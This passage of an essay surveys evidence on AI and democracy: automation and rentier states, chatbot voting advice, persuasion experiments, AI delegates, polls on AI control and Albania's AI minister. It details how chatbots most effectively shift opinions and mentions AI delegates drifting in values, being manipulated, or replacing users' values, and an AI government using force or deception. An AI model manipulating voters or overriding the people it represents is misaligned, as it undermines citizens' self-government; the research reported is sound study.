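Goldstein and Salib think the comparison is mistaken. They point out that, for Beblawi, a large rent from inside the country is not enough to create a rentier state. A Gulf government owns the oil and sells it abroad, so it doesn't need to tax anyone. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on its citizens to pay. They also think redistribution would help ordinary people buy shares in AI, so the state would depend on more and more of them.

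They are right about the definition, but a fully automated economy would meet another of Beblawi's conditions better than any oil state does, because almost nobody would need to work to produce the income. The disagreement is therefore about who would own the machines, since only the owners could withhold the taxes.

A few owners might also use their power against the public. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that a concentrated AI industry could cut off services that whole countries rely on, much as striking workers can shut down a factory. Redistributive payments might not spread ownership widely enough to prevent this, because people who had to spend the whole payment on living costs would buy few shares. A country that wanted broad ownership would probably have to give people shares directly, and perhaps stop them from selling too early. In Alaska, by contrast,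 the state owns the fund and residents receive only the dividend.

Private ownership can also end quickly. In the 1970s, oil-producing states nationalised foreign companies' wells within a few years. A government with its own machine police might seize data centres just as easily, and it would then own its main source of income, as Gulf governments do. Goldstein and Salib's distinction between taxing AI and owning it is therefore sound, but a determined ruler could move from taxing to owning.

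AI is easier to move than oil. Data centres are fixed, but a company can copy a model to another country in hours. Owners who can move their assets have less reason to oppose democracy, on the reasoning in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix, 2021), but they would also be harder for voters to tax. Countries with no AI companies of their own would have even less to tax, and their citizens might depend on money from foreign firms or governments that they had no power to remove.

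Norway's example matters most for timing, because it had working elections, courts and a free press before the oil money came, and it then set rules for saving that money. A democracy could similarly settle the ownership and taxation of AI while its people still have jobs and the bargaining power that comes with them. *Position* also recommends passing the tax early, before governments lose their reason to care. Nothing in the record of oil states suggests that people gain political control more easily after the state has stopped needing them.

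### Rulers who needed people

Every government in this evidence, including the richest oil monarchy, needed human officials and soldiers. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The regime had armed men ready, but local leaders and commanders held back, and the government fell within weeks.

The measured difference between democracy and dictatorship therefore comes from comparing elected governments with dictators who still had some reason to worry about their subjects. If machines replaced those officials and soldiers, a dictator might treat people much worse than the dictators in Bollyky and colleagues' data did. An elected government could also change if its officials were machines and its ministers could no longer follow what they did. So the future difference might be larger or smaller than the historical one.

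Carvalho suggests the closest precedent for a catastrophic outcome is the destruction of indigenous societies under colonialism. He also mentions Japan's samurai, whose skill with the sword lost its value once conscripted peasants had modern rifles. Both groups lost their standing when others no longer needed what they could do. But colonised peoples could rarely vote for the governments that ruled them, so we can't tell from their history how much a vote would have protected people who had lost their economic value.

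History contains no case of government by a capable AI either. An aligned AI that served the public would lack the usual motives of the dictators in these studies, and might build the clinics without an election. Brazilian voters got better care from their politicians once their ballots counted, which is a reason to prefer elections to rule by people who could ignore voters. That doesn't show how those voters would have fared under an aligned AI, or under one that only appeared aligned.

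## Experiments on voters who get information and advice from AI

The voters in the historical record learned about politics from newspapers, neighbours and campaigners. Some people now ask a chatbot, and many more might if machines did all the work. AI could improve an electorate by quickly giving people true information, or make it worse by letting whoever controls the AI steer their opinions. Experiments have measured both effects. Researchers have also begun to test AI systems that help groups reach agreement, and AI delegates that vote on behalf of individuals.

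### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that only 8% of 5,273 US adults surveyed in mid-October said they were using chatbots to find information about the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Of those, 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

Most political use of AI is more mundane than asking whom to vote for. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 248,935 political messages that people had sent to chatbots and found that 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, while another 13% asked for help with writing. If AI changes people's politics, it may do so mainly through the way it explains the news or a new law.

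Regular chatbot users are more willing to ask for voting advice. Yale researchers studied about 2,500 people who used a chatbot at least once a week and lived in states with Senate races. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. When people asked for a choice without describing their views, only Grok named a candidate with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. Once people described their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The researchers did not measure whether the recommended candidates suited the people who asked.

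A Princeton team got a very different result from ChatGPT with scripted questions. In CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), 160 people in five states with close Senate races let a browser extension send the same questions through their own accounts. Some questions gave a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked which candidate to choose. ChatGPT named a better match in only 2 of 576 answers before the election, and in 34 of 616 when the team repeated the audit with 167 people about a week after the vote. The Yale and Princeton results are compatible if ChatGPT usually recommends a candidate only after a longer exchange. If so, audits that ask one question at a time will miss much of the advice voters get.

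The Princeton team also tested whether ChatGPT's memory feature slants its answers towards a user's politics. After the election, turning the feature on moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.08 standard deviations, a difference that chance could explain. On these questions, such a slant was therefore a minor problem at most.

Plain mistakes were more common. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports tests of seven chatbots in October, in which 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. ChatGPT was wrong about one time in ten and Claude one time in three. Anthropic objected that the researchers had connected to Claude in a way that may have switched off some safeguards, but the researchers got similar results through the ordinary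 website. Developers should be able to correct these errors because every registration deadline has a known right answer, whereas a misleading summary of a tax policy is much harder to detect.

### Nine minutes with a persuasive chatbot

The largest experiments measure how far a chatbot can move people's opinions when told to do so. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues.

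In the average condition, the conversation moved opinions 9.4 points further than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

In smaller American experiments, however, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British result on conversation is probably more reliable because the sample was much larger. The two studies largely agree on tailoring. Giving the models personal information about participants added less than half a point in Britain, so there is little support so far for fears about AI that finds each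 voter's psychological weak spot.

Giving people a large quantity of facts worked best. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would change the listener's mind most, and sent only that reply. With this addition, a small, freely available model became about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Controlling the biggest companies would therefore not be enough to keep persuasive AI away from campaigns or foreign governments.

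The gain in persuasion usually came with a loss of accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims the models made and rated 81% of them accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and almost 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

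The false claims do not seem to have helped the models persuade people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Perhaps models make false claims because they run out of good ones when they have to produce more than twenty in one conversation. If so, a campaign might lose little persuasive power by having its AI make only accurate claims, and a rule requiring accuracy would be easier to enforce than if accuracy put campaigns at a disadvantage.

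It is harder to tell what in a conversation changes someone's mind. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment reveals the effect of being given a certain kind of chatbot, but not necessarily the effect of what the chatbot says, because participants help shape the conversation. For example, a therapist and an internet troll would have very different conversations with the same rude chatbot. People who ask for evidence may receive more facts and also be more willing to change their minds.

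*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, tested whether chatbots could persuade voters about actual candidates. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the researchers asked 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then had each talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale.

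The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Scientific American reports samples of about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) gives shifts of up to 10 points in these countries among people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate. Roughly one in ten Canadian and Polish respondents changed which candidate they said they would vote for, compared with one in 25 in the United States. About a third of the American effect remained a month later.

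The chatbots were also less accurate when they argued for right-leaning candidates. The researchers had told them to stick to the facts, but a commentary quoted by Nature Asia notes that such an instruction can't correct an imbalance in what a model has learned. A voter who talked to one chatbot for each side would have heard more falsehoods from the one supporting the right-leaning candidate, even if no campaign intended it.

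Chatbots moved some people towards Harris and others towards Trump in the same election, so their success can't have depended on which candidate was better. Whether this kind of persuasion improves an electorate depends on who instructs the chatbots and whether anyone argues the other side.

No participant in these experiments heard from a rival chatbot. In a real campaign both sides would use AI, and some of the effects might cancel out, leaving an advantage for the side with the better system. That advantage could be substantial, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. This gap is larger than the margin in many close elections, though a point on an opinion scale is not a percentage point of the vote. A company could give its preferred party the better version without spending anything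 on advertising.

Campaigns currently have trouble getting people to talk to their chatbots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent more than 3 million texts during the 2026 campaign and had about 35,000 conversations with voters. If one in 25 of those voters had changed their minds, as in the American experiment, the firm would have persuaded 1,400 people across all its campaigns. Even that estimate is probably too high, because participants in the experiment were paid to keep chatting. A trusted assistant that people already consulted every day would not have this problem.

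### AI against champion debaters

If people could argue as well as machines, human politicians and journalists could at least compete with an AI that misled voters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether people can, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

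The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. Many of the debaters then spent about eight hours studying their old conversations and practising against the AI that had beaten them. In the next round, the AI moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did. Among people who had opposed a position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

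The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. Its lead might be smaller in a televised debate, where neither side can present several hundred words at once. But many people already discuss politics in writing, where an AI president would keep its full advantage over human critics.

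AI can also persuade people to do more for others. In one of the four experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. An AI that argued for foreigners or digital minds might likewise make voters more generous towards them, but such persuasion would presumably also work for undeserving causes.

### Learning political facts

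People who look up facts with a chatbot seem to learn about as much as people who search the web. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports the main trial, run at the UK AI Security Institute with 1,147 British participants. They rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the topics, chosen at random, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots, and rated the statements again.

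Researching a topic widened the gap between people's belief in true statements and their belief in false ones by about a quarter of a point. Chatbots and search differed by only 0.02 points, although the margin of error allowed a difference of up to half the gain. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes instead of 20. *AI chatbots and political learning*, by Taylor and Richey, reports a similar result from two nationally representative American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but broadly no more than people who used Google.

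In a second British trial, with 1,711 participants, Luettgau and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o harmful by telling it either to push a randomly chosen view or to agree with whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction changed people's factual beliefs or political views more than ordinary GPT-4o did. This is surprising given the persuasion experiments, especially as some of the same researchers ran both. It may be because participants came with their own questions to answer instead of being presented with an argument for one position. If people are harder to sway when they choose what to ask, that would be good news for democracies where people who use AI for politics mostly ask it for information.

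Researching a topic made participants agree slightly more with progressive statements, and the change was almost the same with search engines as with chatbots. This suggests that these chatbots added no extra slant, but it doesn't show whether the facts supported those statements or the online sources leaned progressive.

The trials compared two ways of looking something up, and every participant had to use one. An electorate would improve more if AI led people who never looked anything up to start asking questions. In a survey of 2,499 eligible voters just after Britain's 2024 election, Luettgau and colleagues found that as many as 13% may have used a chatbot for relevant political information. Of those who did, 87% considered it accurate. Many of them might otherwise have used a search engine, and their confidence is weak evidence of accuracy, since few people check an answer that sounds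 right.

### Helping groups agree

Voters also have to settle their disagreements, and an early experiment suggested that AI could help. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes their "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a policy question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members then criticise the top-ranked draft, and the system writes a new one.

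The 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Participants' views also moved closer together. The preference is modest, but a machine could mediate for a million groups at once, which no team of human mediators could do.

A group can agree on a mistake, and a statement that satisfies everyone in the group may ignore everyone outside it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* also notes that, despite many demonstrations, researchers have done relatively little to test how well language models support deliberation.

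A later trial, described in Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, let AI representatives deliberate in people's place. Each person's representative ranks a set of possible statements, and the one with the best overall ranking wins. This procedure always produces a consensus, but the paper compares it to a popularity contest, which favours bland statements that nobody objects to and that may be useless in practice. If the question were how to tax the machines, the winning statement might be that everyone should receive a fair share of the machines' income. Supporters of the 50% and 75% rates could both accept that, and the government would still not know which rate to set.

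### Building an AI delegate

The proposal for a parliament of AI delegates assumes that a machine can learn how a particular citizen would vote. Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, tried this with a class of thirty students in 2026. The students first voted yes or no on ten real proposals that shareholders had put to companies, without knowing that Hall would later use these votes as a test, according to Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*.

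Each student then talked to an AI model about how they made such decisions. The system saved the answers in a file and added them to the model's instructions, without training the model further. Some students answered one question after another. One asked the model for questions she would find difficult, another had it argue with him, and a third told it to write a statement of principles based on the newsletters she read. Finally, each delegate voted on the ten original proposals, and Hall counted how often its votes matched its student's.

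The delegates matched their students' votes 62% of the time on average, against 50% for a coin toss. Two delegates got all ten right. If every delegate had had the same 62% chance on every proposal, the chance of two or more perfect scores would have been only about 3%, so some delegates were probably more accurate than others. But ten votes are too few to tell whether the training method made the difference or those two students were just more predictable. A coin toss is also a weak baseline, because if the students had voted yes on 65% of the proposals, a delegate that always voted yes would have done better than these did.

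An error rate of 38% can greatly shrink a national majority. If 55% of citizens support a policy, and supporters' and opponents' delegates make mistakes equally often, about 51% of the delegates will vote for it (0.55 × 0.62 + 0.45 × 0.38). The majority would be reversed if supporters' delegates made mistakes slightly more often than opponents' delegates.

Researchers therefore score delegates in two ways. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) gives a model a profile of each survey respondent, including age, education and ideology, and has it predict that person's vote. One score is the share of respondents whose predicted vote matches the one they reported. The other compares predicted and reported totals for groups, such as people of the same race or ethnicity. Suppose delegates misrepresent 20 out of 100 citizens. If ten errors favour each side, the total is still right. If all 20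 turn supporters into opponents, a policy with 55 supporters gets only 35 votes. So a good score on one measure doesn't rule out serious errors on the other.

AI models can represent a person's political views better when they have more information about that person. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which is based on work by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, describes models trained on volunteers' choices between pairs of policy proposals. The models usually predicted people's choices better than a rule that left-wing citizens always prefer the left-wing candidate's proposals and right-wing citizens the right-wing candidate's. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) summarises earlier research in which models predicted the views of majority groups better than those of minorities and sometimes caricatured groups. This bias was smaller when models had detailed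 information about the individual. An AI delegate may therefore need to know a great deal about members of minorities to represent them well, which is dangerous if the government or a company can read that information.

The voting rule can make AI representatives' errors more or less harmful. *Generative AI voting* tested such representatives on three American presidential elections and on participatory budgeting, in which residents choose local projects to fund. It argues that fair voting rules are reasonably resistant to the representatives' biases and inconsistencies. This makes sense for a budget that can pay for several projects, because a few wrong votes may change only one of them, whereas in a presidential election they could change the winner.

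AI delegates copy consistent rules more easily than they copy people. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall built a delegate to imitate ISS, a firm that advises large investors on shareholder votes. The delegate agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 proposals, but small changes to its instructions altered this rate noticeably. Hall also found that people who write proposals can sometimes manipulate delegates into changing their votes.

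Other faults come from the information that models can access and the work they do. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* reports that AI models advised left-wing voters in Japan to support the Japanese Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website but very little from established newspapers. Hall's group also found that AI agents' stated values drifted as they worked, and that dull, repetitive tasks made them more likely to express Marxist grievances. An AI delegate that matched its citizen's values when first tested might therefore need testing again a few months later.

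Negotiation was harder still. Hall put his students' delegates into a mock legislature, gave each 100 tokens for buying and selling votes, and stopped the students from intervening. One delegate sensibly sold its vote on an issue its student cared little about and spent the tokens on issues he cared about more. Another voted against every one of its student's preferences. Many spent tokens on votes that were already going their way. The delegates knew something about what their students wanted, but almost nothing about how much the students wanted it or what they would give up for it, which anyone bargaining for someone else needs to know.

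The delegates ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that much stronger ones have since overtaken. Better models would probably waste fewer tokens. But the students noticed that they didn't know what they thought about many of the proposals, and better models might not solve that problem.

### The vote people would cast if they knew more

All these tests treat a person's actual vote or stated choice as the right answer, so a delegate that scored 100% would still repeat all of that person's mistakes.

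*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes two roles that such a system could play. A delegate votes as the person would now, while a trustee judges what would serve the person's interests over time. In the experiments, models voted on policies in each role on behalf of 100 imaginary Americans, whose biographies GPT-4o had written. Each model also voted without a biography, to reveal its default opinion.

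In *From Delegates to Trustees*, the trustees' votes were closer to the expert view on questions where experts largely agree, and closer to the model's default opinion on contested questions. A trustee that is free to correct someone's factual mistake is therefore also free to replace their values with its own, and the citizen may not be able to tell which has happened. The voters were imaginary, so the study couldn't test whether they would accept the correction.

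Researchers could test whether an AI can predict people's informed preferences. They could have it predict how each participant would vote after a month of study, seal the predictions, and then give the participants a month of balanced reading and discussion. If the predictions matched the participants' later votes better than the votes they cast beforehand did, the predictions would contain some information about their informed preferences. The choice of reading would still influence the result, so opposing sides would have to agree on it. For questions such as whether to give AIs the vote, even a month might not be enough for opinions to settle.

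Hall says the aim is to help people interpret their values without quietly replacing them. Some of his students felt that the model had put into words a principle they already held. At other times they felt they were letting it think for them. A student could say the delegate was right after either experience, so approval after the fact is a poor test of whether it replaced their values, unless people have also heard the best case against its choice.

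### Voters with jobs, and decisions without scores

The people in the persuasion experiments came largely from websites that pay for small tasks, so they had a financial reason to concentrate. They also lived in economies that still ran on human labour. Voters without work could have far more time to check what a chatbot told them, but they could also spend several hours a day with it, depend on it for company as well as news, and get their income from the government or company that ran it. Nine-minute chats can't show what ten years of this would do, or even whether the effects of repeated persuasion would add up or wear off as people learned to resist it.

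Newer systems could also change the results in either direction. The British knowledge trials used GPT-4o and models of similar age, and their successors may be better informed and more persuasive. In the persuasion experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness, while changes in later training sometimes had a larger effect. Developers therefore have some choice over whether their models become better at informing people or at persuading them.

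Most of the experiments measure beliefs, opinions or agreement, not whether groups make better decisions. A more direct test would have groups vote, with and without AI advice, on real past policy choices whose results are known but unfamiliar to the participants, such as two tax reforms in a distant country. Researchers could vary whether everyone used the same adviser, to test whether sharing one makes the group less accurate, as it does in the mathematical models. They could also have two advisers argue opposite sides. Votes could be scored by which reform raised incomes, but no score would settle how much of that income the voters ought to have shared with people abroad.

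## Surveys of what voters want, and an early case of AI in office

The most direct evidence about voters' values, the third part of electorate quality, comes from opinion polls and single-issue votes. Researchers can't score an opinion about who deserves a share the way they can score a vote on a tax by its effect on incomes. Nearly all the people who were polled or voted live in economies that still run on human work, so their answers describe the electorate that would enter full automation and may not describe the one that would emerge from it.

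### Human control, but by which humans?

The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

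In late September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered US voters about AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. On whether to build superintelligence, most voters are closer to Mowshowitz, who would rather not, than to Alexander.

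Voters are less clear about what they would give up. In a poll of 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Both would be possible if China slowed down too. If it refused, voters would have to choose, and we can't predict their choice from a poll that covers each wish separately.

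"Human control" is also ambiguous, because an AI that obeyed only the chief executive of the company that made it would still count as under human control. Americans seem to want human control of AI more than they trust any of the people who might exercise it. In a poll of 1,690 US adults on 18–19 June, Verasight (2026) found that 81% would let the federal government block the release of AI systems it considered risky, but only 49% said that the government, rather than technology companies, should have the final say on safety standards. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither main party to handle AI well.

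### Sharing the machines' income

In the same Verasight poll, 69% of respondents supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Support fell only to 64% when the question linked the idea to Senator Bernie Sanders. The fund would make the public their largest shareholder, although citizens would still depend on whoever managed it.

CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) tested 79 economic policies. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy, then chose to support or oppose it, with no option to be undecided. Majorities supported 61 of the 79 policies. The twelve most popular each had at least 70% support, a lead of at least 40 percentage points.

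Policies on jobs and training, such as retraining workers, were significantly more popular than those on taxation, income support or ownership. Retraining is useful only if there are jobs to train for, so full automation would make the policies that voters like best pointless. CSAIP, which both develops AI policies and polls on them, warns that popular policies may not be effective.

Voters were less generous in an actual vote. On 3 November 2026 Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on residents worth more than $1 billion, as Austin (2026) reports in *California Prop. 40 fails*. Most of the money would have gone to health care. The campaign against the measure was one of the most expensive in the state's history, according to BTPM's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026).

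Other states' votes on tax were mixed. Byrne (2026), in *How statewide ballot measure results compare with candidate results*, reports that Washington kept its tax on household incomes above $1 million, while North Carolina lowered its constitutional cap on income tax rates from 7% to 3.5%.

These results weaken Goldstein and Salib's prediction that voters will insist on sharing the output of machines, but they don't refute it. Almost no Californian would have paid the billionaire tax, so voters were not protecting their own money. They may have reasonably feared that billionaires would move away and stop paying the state's ordinary taxes, or the advertising may have misled them. We can't tell which from the result alone. Californians also still had wages, and people with no income of their own might have voted differently.

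### Animals, future people and digital minds

Voters sometimes protect beings who can't vote. BTPM reports that Washington, D.C., voted overwhelmingly in November to ban the force-feeding of birds and the sale of foie gras, and that Denver approved a similar measure. Few people eat foie gras, so the bans required no sacrifice from most voters. In 2024 Denver's voters had rejected a proposal to close the city's lamb slaughterhouse by nearly two to one, after a campaign that emphasised the workers' jobs. Full automation would remove the argument about jobs, but people would still want to eat lamb.

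People's answers about future generations depend heavily on how researchers ask. In 1994 the economists Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney published surveys in which American households chose between programmes that would save lives at different times. The median respondent treated 45 lives saved in a hundred years as equal to one life saved now. Shane Frederick showed in 2003 that other versions of the question produced a much smaller preference for people alive today, or none. Some respondents may have preferred the immediate programme because they doubted that the distant one would work, not because they cared less about future people.

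A more recent survey on climate change is encouraging. Peter Andre and colleagues reported in 2024 that 69% of nearly 130,000 people interviewed in 125 countries said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would do the same. This fits the theory of moral public goods, in which people hold back because they expect others not to pay. But respondents didn't have to pay anything when they said yes, and climate change also harms people alive now.

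The main source on public attitudes to digital minds is the Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 3,500 US adults, conducted in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AIs (those that can have experiences), and 69% supported a ban on developing them. Someone could consistently hold both views, because a ban would avoid creating beings to whom people might owe something.

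If a ban failed and companies created digital minds, perhaps without realising it, the 38% who favoured rights would have to win over many others before a majority would protect those minds. One in five respondents believed that some existing AI systems were already sentient. The survey didn't ask people to give up any income for the sake of AIs, as they might have to in an economy that ran on AI labour.

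### Votes on data centres

On the same day as the California tax vote, voters in American towns and counties decided 41 local measures on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI needs. They favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for industrial projects. In the other 40, voters approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected several proposals that would have let companies build. Nine of these 40 results were not binding.

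These votes are weak evidence of how powerful people want AI to be. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists voters' worries as water, electricity, land and noise, all of which affect people nearby whether a data centre runs a superintelligence or stores photos. Local voters are well placed to judge these effects but have less reason to consider what happens elsewhere, and a company that can't build in one Ohio town may build in another.

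The bans may help some of the companies that voters wanted to restrain. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) advises investors that existing data centres will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. It adds that state law often protects projects already approved.

Some communities also voted to keep future decisions for themselves. Grove City, Ohio, will now require voter approval for very large developments, including any that would cover more than 50 acres or draw more than 20 megawatts. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

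Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, write that very few if any direct votes have been held on transformative technologies such as electricity, or on powerful ones such as nuclear energy. There was at least one, in 1978, when Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a nuclear power station that their government had already built at Zwentendorf. The station never opened. A national vote can therefore stop a powerful technology even after the money is spent, though the margin was so narrow that a slightly different campaign could have reversed the result.

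Companies can also try to choose what voters are asked. In December 2025 OpenAI proposed a California ballot measure on children's use of chatbots that largely repeated existing law. It competed with a stricter measure from the charity Common Sense Media, and critics said OpenAI aimed to block stronger protections. The two sides agreed on a joint proposal in January (Jefferson Public Radio, *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids*, 2026). By September the state's legislature and governor had enacted their own limits on children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026).

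### Advice or decisions

In January 2019, well before ChatGPT existed, IE University in Spain polled 2,500 European adults. A quarter of them would have preferred AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). Two years later, just over half of the Europeans the university surveyed favoured replacing some members of parliament with AI.

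Support probably didn't double in two years. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) describes the second question, which was about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving their seats to an AI with access to people's data. Someone who only wanted fewer politicians might have said yes. Opinion also varied by country, with 69% of British respondents against the idea.

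The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asks about AI in online surveys called Global Dialogues. In the ninth round, 36.6% of the 1,103 respondents, who came from 69 countries, thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% chose an AI that decided for them, while 49.7% chose an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided.

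People who thought AI could decide better outnumbered those who wanted it to decide by roughly ten to one. This is partly because respondents didn't want anyone to decide for them, since only 8.4% chose a human who would do so. That result is also a problem for parliaments, whose members decide on behalf of voters. Respondents were similarly cautious about AI delegates. While 26.6% would let an AI represent their arguments, only 9.5% would be comfortable sending one to a meeting in their place.

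Doubts about competence don't fully explain the resistance to AI decisions. CIP asked people to assume that AI decided more accurately than humans, and 65.8% still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, while 70.6% said the same about criminal sentences. At least 45% of every demographic group accepted the explanation that humans should decide because they are affected and the AI isn't. This resembles the argument that people deserve a vote because they have to obey the law. That reason would not apply to AIs that could suffer, and in CIP's *How the World Lives with AI*, one in three people believed that their AI might be conscious.

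The participants came from a website that pays people to answer surveys, and 67% were under 35, so CIP doesn't present them as representative of any country. Its figures for 2025 also appear to conflict. Agnew, CIP's research director, writes that 37% thought AI could make better decisions than their government representatives, but CIP's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% for an almost identical statement about local representatives. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives the same 58% for a different finding, that people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. For decisions, 37% is probably the right figure, since the ninth round produced nearly the same number.

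Few people have thought about these questions for long, and the experiments with persuasive chatbots suggest that one short conversation could shift their answers. A single campaign, especially one run by AI, might reverse a small majority for or against AI government. Answers collected after several weeks of balanced discussion would be better evidence of what people value.

Even if people's answers were stable, their importance would depend on what makes an outcome good. If self-government is good in itself, or welfare means getting what one prefers, then people's wish to make the rules themselves is a direct reason to let them. For someone who cares mainly about preventing catastrophe, or about beings with no vote, the 65.8% figure is no evidence that AI would make worse rules. It does suggest that an AI government would face widespread opposition, which it might have to overcome by force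 or deception.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. Diella had started that year as a chatbot on the government's website, where it helped people get official documents. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that Albania's state information agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

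Rama said Diella would manage and award all public contracts and make them completely free of corruption. These contracts had long been a source of corruption scandals, and Albania has to reduce corruption to join the European Union, which it wants to do by 2030. According to the Greek newspaper *Ta Nea*, Rama later argued that technology has no friends and doesn't fear reprisals, while Albania is a country of cousins.

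Despite its title, Diella could not legally be a minister, because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for election to parliament and a computer program is not. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and opposition politicians called the arrangement unconstitutional. Parliament approved the cabinet with 82 of its 140 votes. The Greek news site Reporter noted that, at the time of the announcement, the government had given no details of who would supervise Diella or how it would prevent manipulation.

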